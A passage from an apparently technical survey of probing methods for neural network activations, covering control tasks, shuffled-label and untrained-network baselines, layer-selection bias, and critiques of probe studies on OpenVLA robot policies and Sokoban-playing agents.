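| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

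All six probes tag real text about equally well, but those with a hidden layer also learn at least 88% of the random tags. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on layer 1 from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity. Voita and Titov argue that measuring description length reveals the same memorization without having to search for a selective probe.

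Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison on 25 language models and six languages. Their probes predicted a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Probes with a hidden layer were usually less selective than linear ones, even where they were more accurate. Li and Subramani attribute the extra accuracy partly to memorization. In Turkish, however, the hidden layer increased selectivity in several model families, especially for base forms.

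Selectivity works better for choosing between probes on the same vectors than for comparing layers. In Li and Subramani's results for Llama 3 8B, a linear probe's accuracy on inflection rises from 91.2% at the shallowest layer to 96.2% at the deepest, while its selectivity rises from 4 points to 50. Nearly all of the rise in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy falls from 87% to 47% because individual words become harder to recognize deeper in the network. A probe can therefore have higher selectivity on activations than on embeddings because words are harder to recognize from the activations, even if the real label is no easier to predict.

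Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, showed in another way that accuracy on random tags depends on the vectors as well as the probe. A linear probe learned 48.8% of the random tags from the trained GPT-2 and 35.8% from a copy with random weights. For a probe with hidden layers, the figures were 69.6% and 45.7%. They also tested a method that trains a short prefix to make GPT-2 itself answer with the tag. This method ranked worst of the three on selectivity but best on the random-network control, where it did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag and the other two did far better than that.

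Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of the control task. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the task is not much like language. The best solution is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training set, so a researcher who maximizes selectivity chooses probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorizing, since people also learn words that way. They propose measuring the gain over a simpler version of the activation, such as the word's own embedding, which they obtain with a "control function". According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

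Belinkov also points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences. Dynamics raise the same difficulty because the state of an Othello board after twenty moves, for example, doesn't belong to any one word, so there is no obvious unit to label at random.

### Shuffled labels

When labels change over time, elapsed time is a more serious confound than memorized words. Fewer squares are empty as an Othello game goes on, so a probe that uses only the move number will beat chance. The position vectors in many transformers make the move number easy to decode.

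Swapping labels between whole sequences while keeping their order can test whether a probe has learned more than the effect of position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used this control on networks tracking a state that updates with every symbol, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. The control probe had to predict one sequence's states from another's vectors, so it could learn which states are common at each position but nothing about the particular sequence. On a task with nested brackets, position alone gives 24.2% accuracy, the control probes averaged between 24.2% and 24.3%, and the real probes reached 100%.

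*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to test whether its probes rely on position. The probes predict whether a hidden state from some point in a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when the researchers patch it back into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could use position to predict success. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying a state's position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes must therefore distinguish states that recover the answer from states at the same position that don't.

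Shuffling labels example by example is a much weaker test, because no probe can predict labels on new examples if they have no connection to the inputs, however much it is able to compute. A score above chance would reveal a leak between the training and test sets or a bug in the code, so the test is worth running, but a score at chance reveals nothing about the probe's power. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a probe with its own attention layer to predict the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The probe scored 88.0%, against 31.9% for a linear probe. Because an attention probe can do some of the computation itself, the paper also trained one on random labels. That probe did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that the real probe reads out information without performing extra computation. This doesn't follow, since a probe that did perform extra computation would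 also score at chance on random labels.

### Random vectors

Some studies keep the labels and replace the activations with random numbers. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labeled 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". A linear probe was 94% accurate on activations from BERT's last layer and 47% accurate on random Gaussian vectors with the same length and variance.

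A probe that always answered "others" would get 70%. The control scored lower because the training procedure gave extra weight to rare labels, which made the probe guess them too often. But even a properly calibrated random-vector control would show little. Each token gets its own random Gaussian vector, unrelated to the word, so the vectors carry no information. Any representation that identifies the word will beat them, including a plain word list. Such a list would do well on this dataset because all 25 causality tokens come from seven words, 11 of them "for" and six "therefore", and most character tokens are pronouns. Bei and colleagues themselves propose a baseline that uses only parts of speech. Beating Gaussian vectors shows only that the activations have some connection to the text, which is not enough to support a claim about dynamics.

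### Untrained networks

The untrained control tests whether the architecture alone can produce a gap. A researcher gives the same network random weights, trains the same kind of probe on its activations, and compares the scores with those from the trained network. Random weights can make a label more readable than it was at layer 0.

Attention moves information between positions even in an untrained network. With small random weights, a head attends almost evenly to every unmasked position, so it adds roughly the average of their vectors, multiplied by a random matrix, to the current position. In Othello, this gives each activation a record of all the moves so far, from which a linear probe should be able to decode which squares are occupied. Much of the improvement that Nanda and colleagues saw in their probe for empty squares across the first attention layer may therefore not have required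 training the network.

Feed-forward layers add nonlinear features. In the negation example, the label is the XOR of $p$ (positive adjective) and $n$ ("not"). Now add one ReLU unit with arbitrary weights, $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7p+0.9n-0.4)$. Its value is 0 for "terrible", 0.3 for "wonderful", 0.5 for "not terrible" and 1.2 for "not wonderful". A linear probe that also sees $h$ can compute the label exactly:

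$$2.5p+3.5n-5h$$

Almost any unit that is active for some of the four phrases and inactive for others would be enough to make the label readable, and a feed-forward layer has thousands of units. So the label that became readable in the first eight layers of Leung's Gemma model could have become partly readable in an untrained copy too. Random layers can also lower a score, because what they add to the vector may obscure what was readable before.

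*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks with an untrained one. When the probes were trained on all the labeled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on a finer set of more than 1,300 grammatical categories. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, while the best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer categories. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognizing combinations of neighboring words and memorizing their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighboring words, and the untrained network beat every trained one. Running the untrained control with several amounts of probe data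 can therefore separate memorized context from learned structure.

Layers with random weights produced most of ELMo's gain at classifying how two phrases relate, but results for transformers vary more. In Li, Cotterell and Sachan's tests of GPT-2, a linear probe identified 38.8% of parts of speech correctly when the network's weights were random and 89.6% when they were trained, while guessing the most common tag got 12.6%. Across their five tasks, the random network achieved between none and about a third of the trained network's improvement over guessing the most common label.

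Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and tested whether the models represent who did what to whom. Given a question such as "Who took a walk?", a linear layer had to mark the answer in a sentence. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones.

| Transformer parameters | Random blocks (F1, %) | Trained blocks (F1, %) | Difference |
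|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 14.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 18.1 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 18.6 |

Random blocks reach more than half the score of trained blocks in every case, but the difference grows with size and is far larger than the variation between random seeds. Both columns include some training on the task, because the researchers trained the token embeddings on it. With the embeddings fixed and only 500 training examples, probes on the pretrained layers scored between 10% and 26%.

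One random network is a single draw, and another might score higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the control into a statistical test. (In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity with the standard analysis of the time.) The researcher probes $B$ copies of the network, each with new random weights, and counts how many of their scores $T^{(b)}$ reach the trained network's score $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$:

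$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T^{(b)}\ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty random copies of a network are enough for a p-value below 0.05. In a comparison with 100 random copies of BERT, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since the token embeddings already make much of it readable.

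Studies also differ in what they randomize. Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2, including its embeddings, whereas Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put a random layer on top. Hewitt and Liang's design is better for measuring a probe's improvement over layer 0, because the trained and random networks start from the same embeddings and any difference must come from the trained blocks. The scale of the random weights also matters because it determines how much the blocks add relative to the embedding.

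If a probe predicts the label clearly better from the trained network's activations than from an untrained network's, training made the label easier to read. This comparison doesn't show whether the network uses the label, or whether it learned the label from the dynamics or from something that tends to accompany them.

### Equal treatment for activations and baseline

Token embeddings are as long as the activations, but static word vectors and text embeddings may be shorter or longer. A linear probe has one weight per entry for each output, and once it has as many weights as training examples, it can fit almost any labels exactly, including random ones. Longer vectors may help a probe by giving it more information, or hurt it through overfitting. To separate these effects, researchers can reduce both sets of vectors to the same length with principal component analysis, which finds the directions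 along which the vectors vary most, and repeat the comparison at several lengths. They should fit the reduction on the training set only. Rescaling every entry to the same variance before the reduction also helps, because a few enormous entries can account for most of the variance, as Li and Subramani found in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia.

These entries also complicate tuning. In ridge regression, the usual linear probe with a penalty on large weights, multiplying every vector by 100 has the same effect on the predictions as dividing the penalty by 10,000. The largest entries reach about 8,000 in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, so the same penalty can be strong for one set of vectors and negligible for another. A fair comparison requires the same search over penalties, with the same number of attempts, for every layer and for the baseline. For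 control labels, however, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reuses the penalty chosen for the real labels, which makes sense because selectivity is meant to describe that probe.

Activations and token embeddings should also be pooled in the same way. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks how models come to distinguish moral from immoral sentences during training, averages the vectors over all tokens at every layer. On its hardest dataset, it also trains a classifier on word counts, weighted toward rarer words, and requires the probe on activations to outperform it by at least 10 percentage points. This requirement helps detect labels that depend on vocabulary alone. Comparing an activation with the embedding at the same token position is of limited help, because the embedding contains no information about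 the rest of the input, while the activation can.

Splitting activations from the same document between training and test sets can by itself create a gap between a probe on activations and the token-embedding baseline. Suppose a researcher gives each of 500 stories a random label, takes 20 activations from each story, and divides the activations at random between the two sets. A probe can learn to associate each story's characters and events with its label, and so score well above chance on meaningless labels. The embedding of a single word such as "the" can't identify the story, so the baseline stays near chance. Keeping each game, episode or document entirely in one set removes this advantage. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses probes to identify which of nine sentences the researchers injected into a model's activations. It uses five-fold cross-validation and keeps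 all trials for a passage in the same fold. Grouped splits don't show whether a probe would work on a different kind of story or game.

### The best of sixteen layers

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one. Suppose a model has 16 layers and a probe's true accuracy is 70% at each of them. Suppose its true accuracy is also 70% on two versions of the baseline, such as the last token's embedding and the average of all the token embeddings. With 400 independent test examples, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma=\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/400}$, or about 2.3 percentage points.

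If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of $k$ scores is on average $m_k$ standard deviations above the true value, where $m_2\approx0.56$ and $m_{16}\approx1.77$. The best of the 16 layers will therefore score about 74.0% and the better of the two baselines about 71.3%, a gap of nearly three points even though all 18 representations are equally good. With a single baseline, the expected gap is about four points.

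Real scores are not independent. The same examples are hard at every layer, and neighboring layers have similar vectors. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, each score is the sum of a shared error and an error of its own, and only the second kind affects which one comes out best. The expected gap becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\big(m_{16}-m_2\big)\approx1.2\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.9 between scores, the gap produced by selection alone shrinks from nearly three points to 0.9. But the noise in the difference between two scores shrinks by the same factor, since its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Selection alone therefore yields a gap of about 0.85 standard errors whatever the correlation, or 1.25 with a single baseline. A gap of that size isn't significant by itself, but it can push a small real difference over the significance threshold.

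Nested selection removes the bias. The researcher picks the best layer and the best baseline on validation data, then scores only those two on the test set. Chance differences that favored a layer on the validation data don't carry over to new examples, so the expected gap between equally good representations is zero. With cross-validation, the researcher repeats the selection inside each training portion and may pick different layers for different folds. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* partly follows this procedure. It selected the layer and strength of its injections for the final model by cross-validation over random seeds, then used the same setting for every earlier stage of training. This keeps the stages comparable, though it may favor the final model.

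A paired test then shows whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. Both probes predict the same test examples, so the researcher can average the differences between their scores on each document. If the two representations are equally good, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so flipping the signs at random thousands of times shows how often an average this large arises by chance. In the example, with a correlation of 0.9, pairing reduces the standard error from 3.2 points to 1.0. The unit should be the document rather than the token or frame, because errors within a document tend to go together. Pairing alone doesn't correct for selection. If the researcher picked the best layer on the test set, the paired test won't remove the resulting inflation from the gap.

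Testing every layer separately makes false positives more likely, and sixteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of producing at least one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a fully random BERT, in which several directions at several layers correlate significantly with the sentiment of film reviews. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove these false positives, but no correction within a paper can account for labels, prompts or models that the researchers tried and did not report.

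### Matching controls to explanations

| Rival explanation of the gap | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorized a label for each word | Control task with one random label per word | Accuracy on the control also depends on the vectors, and many dynamic labels don't belong to a word |
| The probe reads elapsed time | Labels swapped between whole sequences, or among examples at the same position | Other cues that accompany the label |
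| Test data leaked into training | Random labels, one per document | How much the probe can compute by itself |
| The activations carry no information about the input | Random Gaussian vectors | Nearly everything, including whether word identity is enough |
| The architecture makes the label readable without training | Trained embeddings with many sets of random blocks | Whether the model uses the label |
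| The baseline received less input | Pooled or concatenated embeddings, or word counts | Word order, if the baseline discards it |
| The activations had longer vectors or a better-tuned probe | Equal length, equal scaling and the same search over settings | Information lost in shortening the vectors |
| The probe recognizes the episode | Splits by whole game, episode or document | Performance on new kinds of episodes |
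| The researcher reported the best of many scores | Layer and baseline chosen on validation data, then a paired test by document | Labels and models that the researcher tried but did not report |

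## Robot policies and game-playing agents

OpenVLA learned to control robot arms by imitating nearly one million recorded demonstrations. It was trained to match the demonstrator's next movement, with no objective for predicting the next camera image. Molinari and colleagues asked whether the model had nevertheless learned how scenes change. Their main evidence is the performance gap between probes on its activations and probes on its embeddings.

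### Predicting how the camera view changes

Molinari and colleagues used probes on OpenVLA to predict the state transition vector, which is the change in the average patch embedding over the next $K$ steps. They chose this target over the current state of the scene because OpenVLA, unlike Othello-GPT, receives a picture of the scene at every step. A probe that located the bowl and the plate would show little more than that the image encoder works.

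Their data came from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as placing a black bowl on a plate. They used 100 episodes from each of its four sections, which contain 66,931 steps in total, or about 167 per episode. At each step they averaged the vectors at the image-patch positions after layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 of the language model's 32 layers. This gave one activation vector $a_t$ of 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe $f$ with weights $\beta$ then minimized the Lasso objective, whose second term pushes unneeded weights toward zero:

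$$\|f(a_t)-(e_{t+K}-e_t)\|^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

They also trained multilayer probes with a hidden layer twice as wide as the input. Some probes received only the activation, and others received both the activation and the embedding $e_t$. The baseline probes received only $e_t$.

The table gives the test R squared of the best probe that had access to activations. The number in brackets is its layer, and "+e" means the probe also received the embedding.

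| LIBERO section | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 (7) | 0.16 (7) | 0.33 (15, +e) | 0.52 (15, +e) |
| Goal | 0.11 (7) | 0.21 (7, +e) | 0.43 (15, +e) | 0.52 (15, +e) |
| Spatial | 0.14 (7) | 0.25 (7, +e) | 0.47 (15, +e) | 0.62 (15, +e) |
| Object | 0.18 (7, +e) | 0.32 (22, +e) | 0.55 (22, +e) | 0.67 (22, +e) |

In all 16 cases, the best activation probe beat the best baseline probe, and most of the confidence intervals did not overlap. Probes on the middle layers did best overall. At layer 30, only one of the four linear probes for one-step changes had a positive R squared. In an early version of OpenVLA, the embeddings sometimes did better, and in versions fine-tuned on LIBERO, the gap was smaller. Linear probes scored higher than multilayer ones in 42 of 48 comparisons and never did significantly worse. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA's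 middle layers contain a world model that emerges during pretraining and can be decoded with a linear probe.

### Why the scores rise with the horizon

A change over 30 steps is easier to predict than a change over one. Molinari and colleagues attribute this to noise, which they found dominates one-step changes and matters less over longer spans. They used Allan variance, a measure that engineers apply to drifting sensors.

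The way they define the target could produce the same pattern. The state transition vector contains $-e_t$, so the present embedding predicts part of it automatically. Take one entry of the embedding and suppose that it fluctuates around a fixed average with constant variance, and that its values $K$ steps apart have correlation $r$. The best linear prediction of the change is then $-(1-r)$ times the present distance from the average, and its R squared is

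$$R^2=\frac{1-r}{2}$$

This gives 0.05 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.5 when there is no correlation. The score rises with the horizon because an unusual scene will probably be more ordinary later, and a probe can exploit that without knowing anything about robots or bowls. The best scores at 30 steps are above 0.5, so this effect can't explain them entirely. But robot episodes also run in a fixed direction, from reaching to grasping to placing, and a probe that detects the stage of the task can predict much of what usually follows. The rise with the horizon is therefore weak evidence for a world model, and the main evidence is the comparison with the embeddings.

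### What the embedding baseline isolates

Molinari and colleagues hold that the baseline isolates the causal effect of OpenVLA's internal computations. This is true in a narrow sense, because only the transformer's blocks lie between the two vectors, so any real difference in score must come from them. That leaves open whether the blocks had to model the dynamics to produce the difference.

Averaging the patches makes this doubtful. For example, if one frame has two patches with values 0 and 2, and another has two patches with values 1 and 1, both average to 1, so no baseline probe can tell the frames apart. But if a feed-forward unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ at each patch before the averaging, the first frame averages to 0.5 and the second to 0. The averaged activations distinguish the frames because the network processed the patches while they were still separate, and a unit with random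 weights could do the same. Part of the gap may therefore come from information that the researchers removed from the baseline by averaging.

Averaging the patch vectors also removes much of the motion from the target. If a mug moves across the table and its patch vectors swap places with those of the bare table, the average does not change. Real patch vectors carry some information about position and surroundings, so the average still reflects some of the motion, but the probes mostly predict how the overall content of the image will change. Molinari and colleagues list mean pooling as a limitation because it rules out interventions and patch-by-patch analysis, but they do not discuss its effect on the baseline.

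The comparison also favored activations, because their best score was chosen from 16 candidates (four layers, two kinds of probe, with or without the embedding), while the baseline's was chosen from two. The reported standard errors range from 0.004 to 0.018, so this selection alone should add at most about 0.02, if those errors are right.

The option of adding the embedding matters more. Twelve of the 16 winning probes received the embedding along with the activation, including all eight at horizons of 10 and 30 steps. As in conditional probing, their wins show that the activation adds information beyond the embedding, but not that the activation alone predicts better. Only the other four wins show that directly. They all come from layer 7 at horizons of one or three steps, with R squared between 0.09 and 0.16.

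Molinari and colleagues tested the significance of 123 probes with a positive R squared by shuffling the labels 100 times, and no shuffled version had any predictive ability. This test is less informative than it looks because it compares the activations with chance, not with the embeddings. A probe on the embeddings would very likely pass too, because the target contains $-e_t$. Shuffling single time steps also breaks up the similarity between neighboring frames, which makes chance performance easier to beat.

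The comparison with the baseline relies instead on confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive steps. The block length is the cube root of the number of test steps. Even if all 10,000 or so test steps formed one set, the blocks would be only 21 steps long. That is too short to keep the 30-step changes together, so the intervals for those changes are probably too narrow.

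The data split is chronological, with the first 70% of steps for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. If the researchers divided each episode this way, every test frame comes from the end of an episode the probe trained on. If they divided the whole dataset in order, most test episodes are new, but frames on either side of each boundary are still nearly identical. Splitting by whole episode, and ideally by task, would show whether the probes predict changes in scenes that were not in the training data.

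The most useful addition to the study would be an untrained control that keeps the trained image embeddings and randomizes only the language model's blocks. The nearest substitute in the study is the early version of OpenVLA. Its weaker pattern supports the view that training matters, provided that nothing else changed between the versions. The fine-tuned models are harder to explain this way. They were trained on the same tasks used in the test, so if the gap measured something that helps a robot act, it should be at least as large in them. Molinari and colleagues take the result as a sign that broad pretraining matters more than fine-tuning on specific tasks.

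Some facts do favor their reading. The advantage appears in every section and at every horizon, and the two vectors have the same length, so the four wins by activations alone can't be due to a longer vector. The target also lies in the embedding space, which should favor the baseline. The study makes it likely that OpenVLA's early and middle layers contain usable information about coming changes beyond what the average embedding offers. It doesn't show how much of that information depends on training, or whether OpenVLA uses any of it to choose a movement. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that even in one policy trained to predict the future, actions draw only weakly on the policy's information about the future.

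### The Koopman argument

Molinari and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that activations reveal the future. It uses the Koopman operator, a tool for studying systems in which a rule $F$ turns each state into the next, $x_{t+1}=F(x_t)$. The operator acts on measurements of the state instead of the state itself. It turns a measurement $g$ into the function that gives the value of $g$ one step later:

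$$(\mathcal K g)(x)=g(F(x))$$

This operator is linear even when $F$ is not. For instance, if $F$ squares a positive number $x$, then $x$ changes nonlinearly, but $\ln x$ doubles at every step. Linear regression can therefore predict a nonlinear system if it uses the right measurements.

In the theorem, the activations at layer 15 are a list of $N$ measurements of the embedding. Least squares uses $M$ examples to fit the matrix that best predicts the measurements' later values from their present ones. As $M$ and then $N$ grow without limit, the predictions converge to the true values, on average over the states the system visits, for any measurement with a finite mean square.

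The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The present embedding must fully determine the next one, which is doubtful for an average of patches. The system must also be ergodic, meaning that a single endless run would visit states in their long-run proportions, whereas LIBERO episodes start, finish a task and stop. Most importantly, the activations must belong to a set of functions rich enough to build any measurement of the embedding. The theorem would hold equally well for such a set built without a neural network, for example from polynomials. It shows that a rich enough description of a deterministic system's present predicts its future, but it assumes that OpenVLA's 4,096 activations are such a description. Molinari and colleagues call their use of activations here a "pragmatic heuristic" and expect some error with finitely many features.

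In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove that representations exist from which a linear probe can recover how a physical quantity will change under a proposed sequence of robot actions. The proof doesn't show that training produces such a representation in any particular policy.

### Other probes on robot policies

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the current state of the scene from OpenVLA's activations at layer 0 and all 32 later layers. The probes predicted whether statements such as "the bowl is on the plate", "the gripper has grasped the bowl" and "the arm should move toward the plate" were true. The team recorded 50 successful episodes from LIBERO's spatial section and kept each episode entirely in the training or the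 test set. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers and clearly lower at layer 0.

These accuracies are hard to judge because the researchers removed statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames but did not balance the rest, so always giving the more common answer could still score very high on some. They also concede that their data lack variety. Only the two black bowls changed places between tasks, and the robot always carried one of them to the plate. They had expected object relations to appear in earlier layers than action states but found no such pattern, and they suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal it. The meaning of the drop at layer 0 depends on the token position, because a probe on the embedding of an instruction word could not detect any change in the scene, while one on the image patches could.

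*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used a target further in the future. For each frame of a successful episode, the probe was trained to predict $0.99^{T-1-t}$, where $T$ is the episode's length and $t$ the current step, so the target rises toward 1 as the episode nears success. For failed episodes, the target is 0 throughout. The study used 311,719 frames from 1,400 episodes and compared OpenVLA with general-purpose image encoders that had never controlled a robot.

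| Source of the features | R squared, new episodes of known tasks | R squared, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, best layer | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| Early version of OpenVLA, best layer | 0.735 | 0.543 |
| DINOv2 (image encoder) | 0.690 | 0.510 |
| CLIP (image encoder) | 0.675 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| Robot's joint and gripper readings | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Elapsed share of the episode | 0.033 | 0.030 |

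A good image encoder provides most of the information the probe needs. On unseen tasks, OpenVLA's best features came from its vision backbone, before the language model had processed anything. On known tasks, OpenVLA's layer 7 beat DINOv2 by 0.065, but it was chosen from several layers, while DINOv2 had only one set of features. The early version of OpenVLA also comes within 0.02 of the final one, so a general lack of information about how an episode will end does not explain the weaker gap that Molinari and colleagues found in that version.

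Zhang and colleagues also checked whether probes relied on shortcuts. They paired frames from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.2. A probe on another policy, π0.5, ranked about 92% of the pairs correctly, which neither the task nor the time step can explain. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) already uses linear probes on π0.5 to monitor a robot while it works.

Even at a matched time step, other cues still correlate with the label. On a successful run, the drawer slides open while the arm pulls back, so a probe can estimate the drawer's position from the arm. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) varied the drawer and arm independently in a simulator. They trained linear probes on ordinary episodes, then set the drawer to six positions for each of four arm postures. Their main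 measure, the gain, is the change in the probe's prediction between the two extreme drawer positions divided by the true change, so an accurate probe has a gain of 1.

On ordinary episodes, the OpenVLA probe misjudged how far the drawer was open by 3.9 mm on average. On the controlled scenes, its error was 75.9 mm and its gain was 0.15, so opening the drawer by 100 mm moved the estimate by only 15 mm. The gain for a faucet's angle was 0.05. Several image encoders with no robot training showed the same gap between accuracy and responsiveness, so the problem is not specific to robot policies.

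This does not prove that OpenVLA lacks the drawer's position, because the controlled scenes combine postures and positions that were absent from the probe's training data. When Kim and colleagues trained the probe on 36 controlled scenes instead of 36 ordinary ones, its gain improved and its error on controlled scenes fell, but its error on ordinary episodes rose. In another test, with a mug that could stand anywhere, the probe was already inaccurate on ordinary data, so the contrast did not appear. Still, the result shows that a high score on recorded episodes can come from information about the arm rather than the object. Molinari and colleagues' target covers the whole image, including the arm, and the objects in their data never move independently of the arm.

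*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies the same principle to instructions, changing only the instruction while keeping the scene and the robot's starting position fixed. Its probes on two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, predict which object the robot should pick up.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in component for predicting what a move will do. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network, not a transformer. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the agent runs through all the layers three times before each move.

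For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The researchers could assign these labels only after the episode ended. The smallest probe used the 32 numbers of a single square and had 160 weights, while a larger one used the surrounding block of nine squares. Baseline probes received the raw observation of the same squares.

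Probes on the agent's activations did far better than the baseline at all three layers, and their results differed little between layers. Giving the probes nine squares instead of one improved the baseline greatly but barely changed the results for the activations. This suggests that missing input caused much of the gap. The raw observation of a single square contains no information about nearby boxes and walls, while the convolutions had already brought that information into the square's activations. The baseline is similar to the embedding of the last move in Othello.

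Another of their experiments avoids this problem by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. A probe on the observation could not have improved during this time because the board stayed the same. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the probes on the activations improved over those passes, so the agent's computation made its later moves easier to predict from the same input.

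Bush and colleagues then tested whether these representations affect behavior. They built levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. The table shows how often the agent solved the level the long way after these changes. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar length.

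| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors (%) | Agent's path, random vectors (%) | Box's path, probe vectors (%) | Box's path, random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors worked much more often than the random vectors, whose effects varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points across five attempts.

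In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) show how much the accuracy with which a probe reads information can differ from the agent's use of that information. They trained their own agent of the same type and used hard levels instead of specially built ones. For each probe, they measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and how often changing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's next action accordingly. The best-case figure counts an intervention as successful if any of the alternative directions works without obviously ruining the level.

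| What the probe predicts | F1 (%) | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the agent's direction is right fairly often, but using it to change the activations has almost no effect on what the agent does. One explanation is that the agent stores a plan for the boxes and derives its own steps from it, so a probe can read the steps even though they don't control the agent's actions. Bush and colleagues got strong effects with the same kind of label, but they used levels where the long route was an acceptable solution and repeated their changes throughout the episode.

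The two groups also disagree about the word "planning". Bush and colleagues describe cases in which the agent seems to draft a route, find it blocked and replace it, and they compare this to a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues agree that the agent holds a plan, which their box probe reads up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that it keeps several plans at once and compares their value, though they have low confidence in that negative result.

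### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models*, without using probes, that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, and that anyone who can query the agent can extract this model. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

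The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The error of the extracted model then satisfies

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

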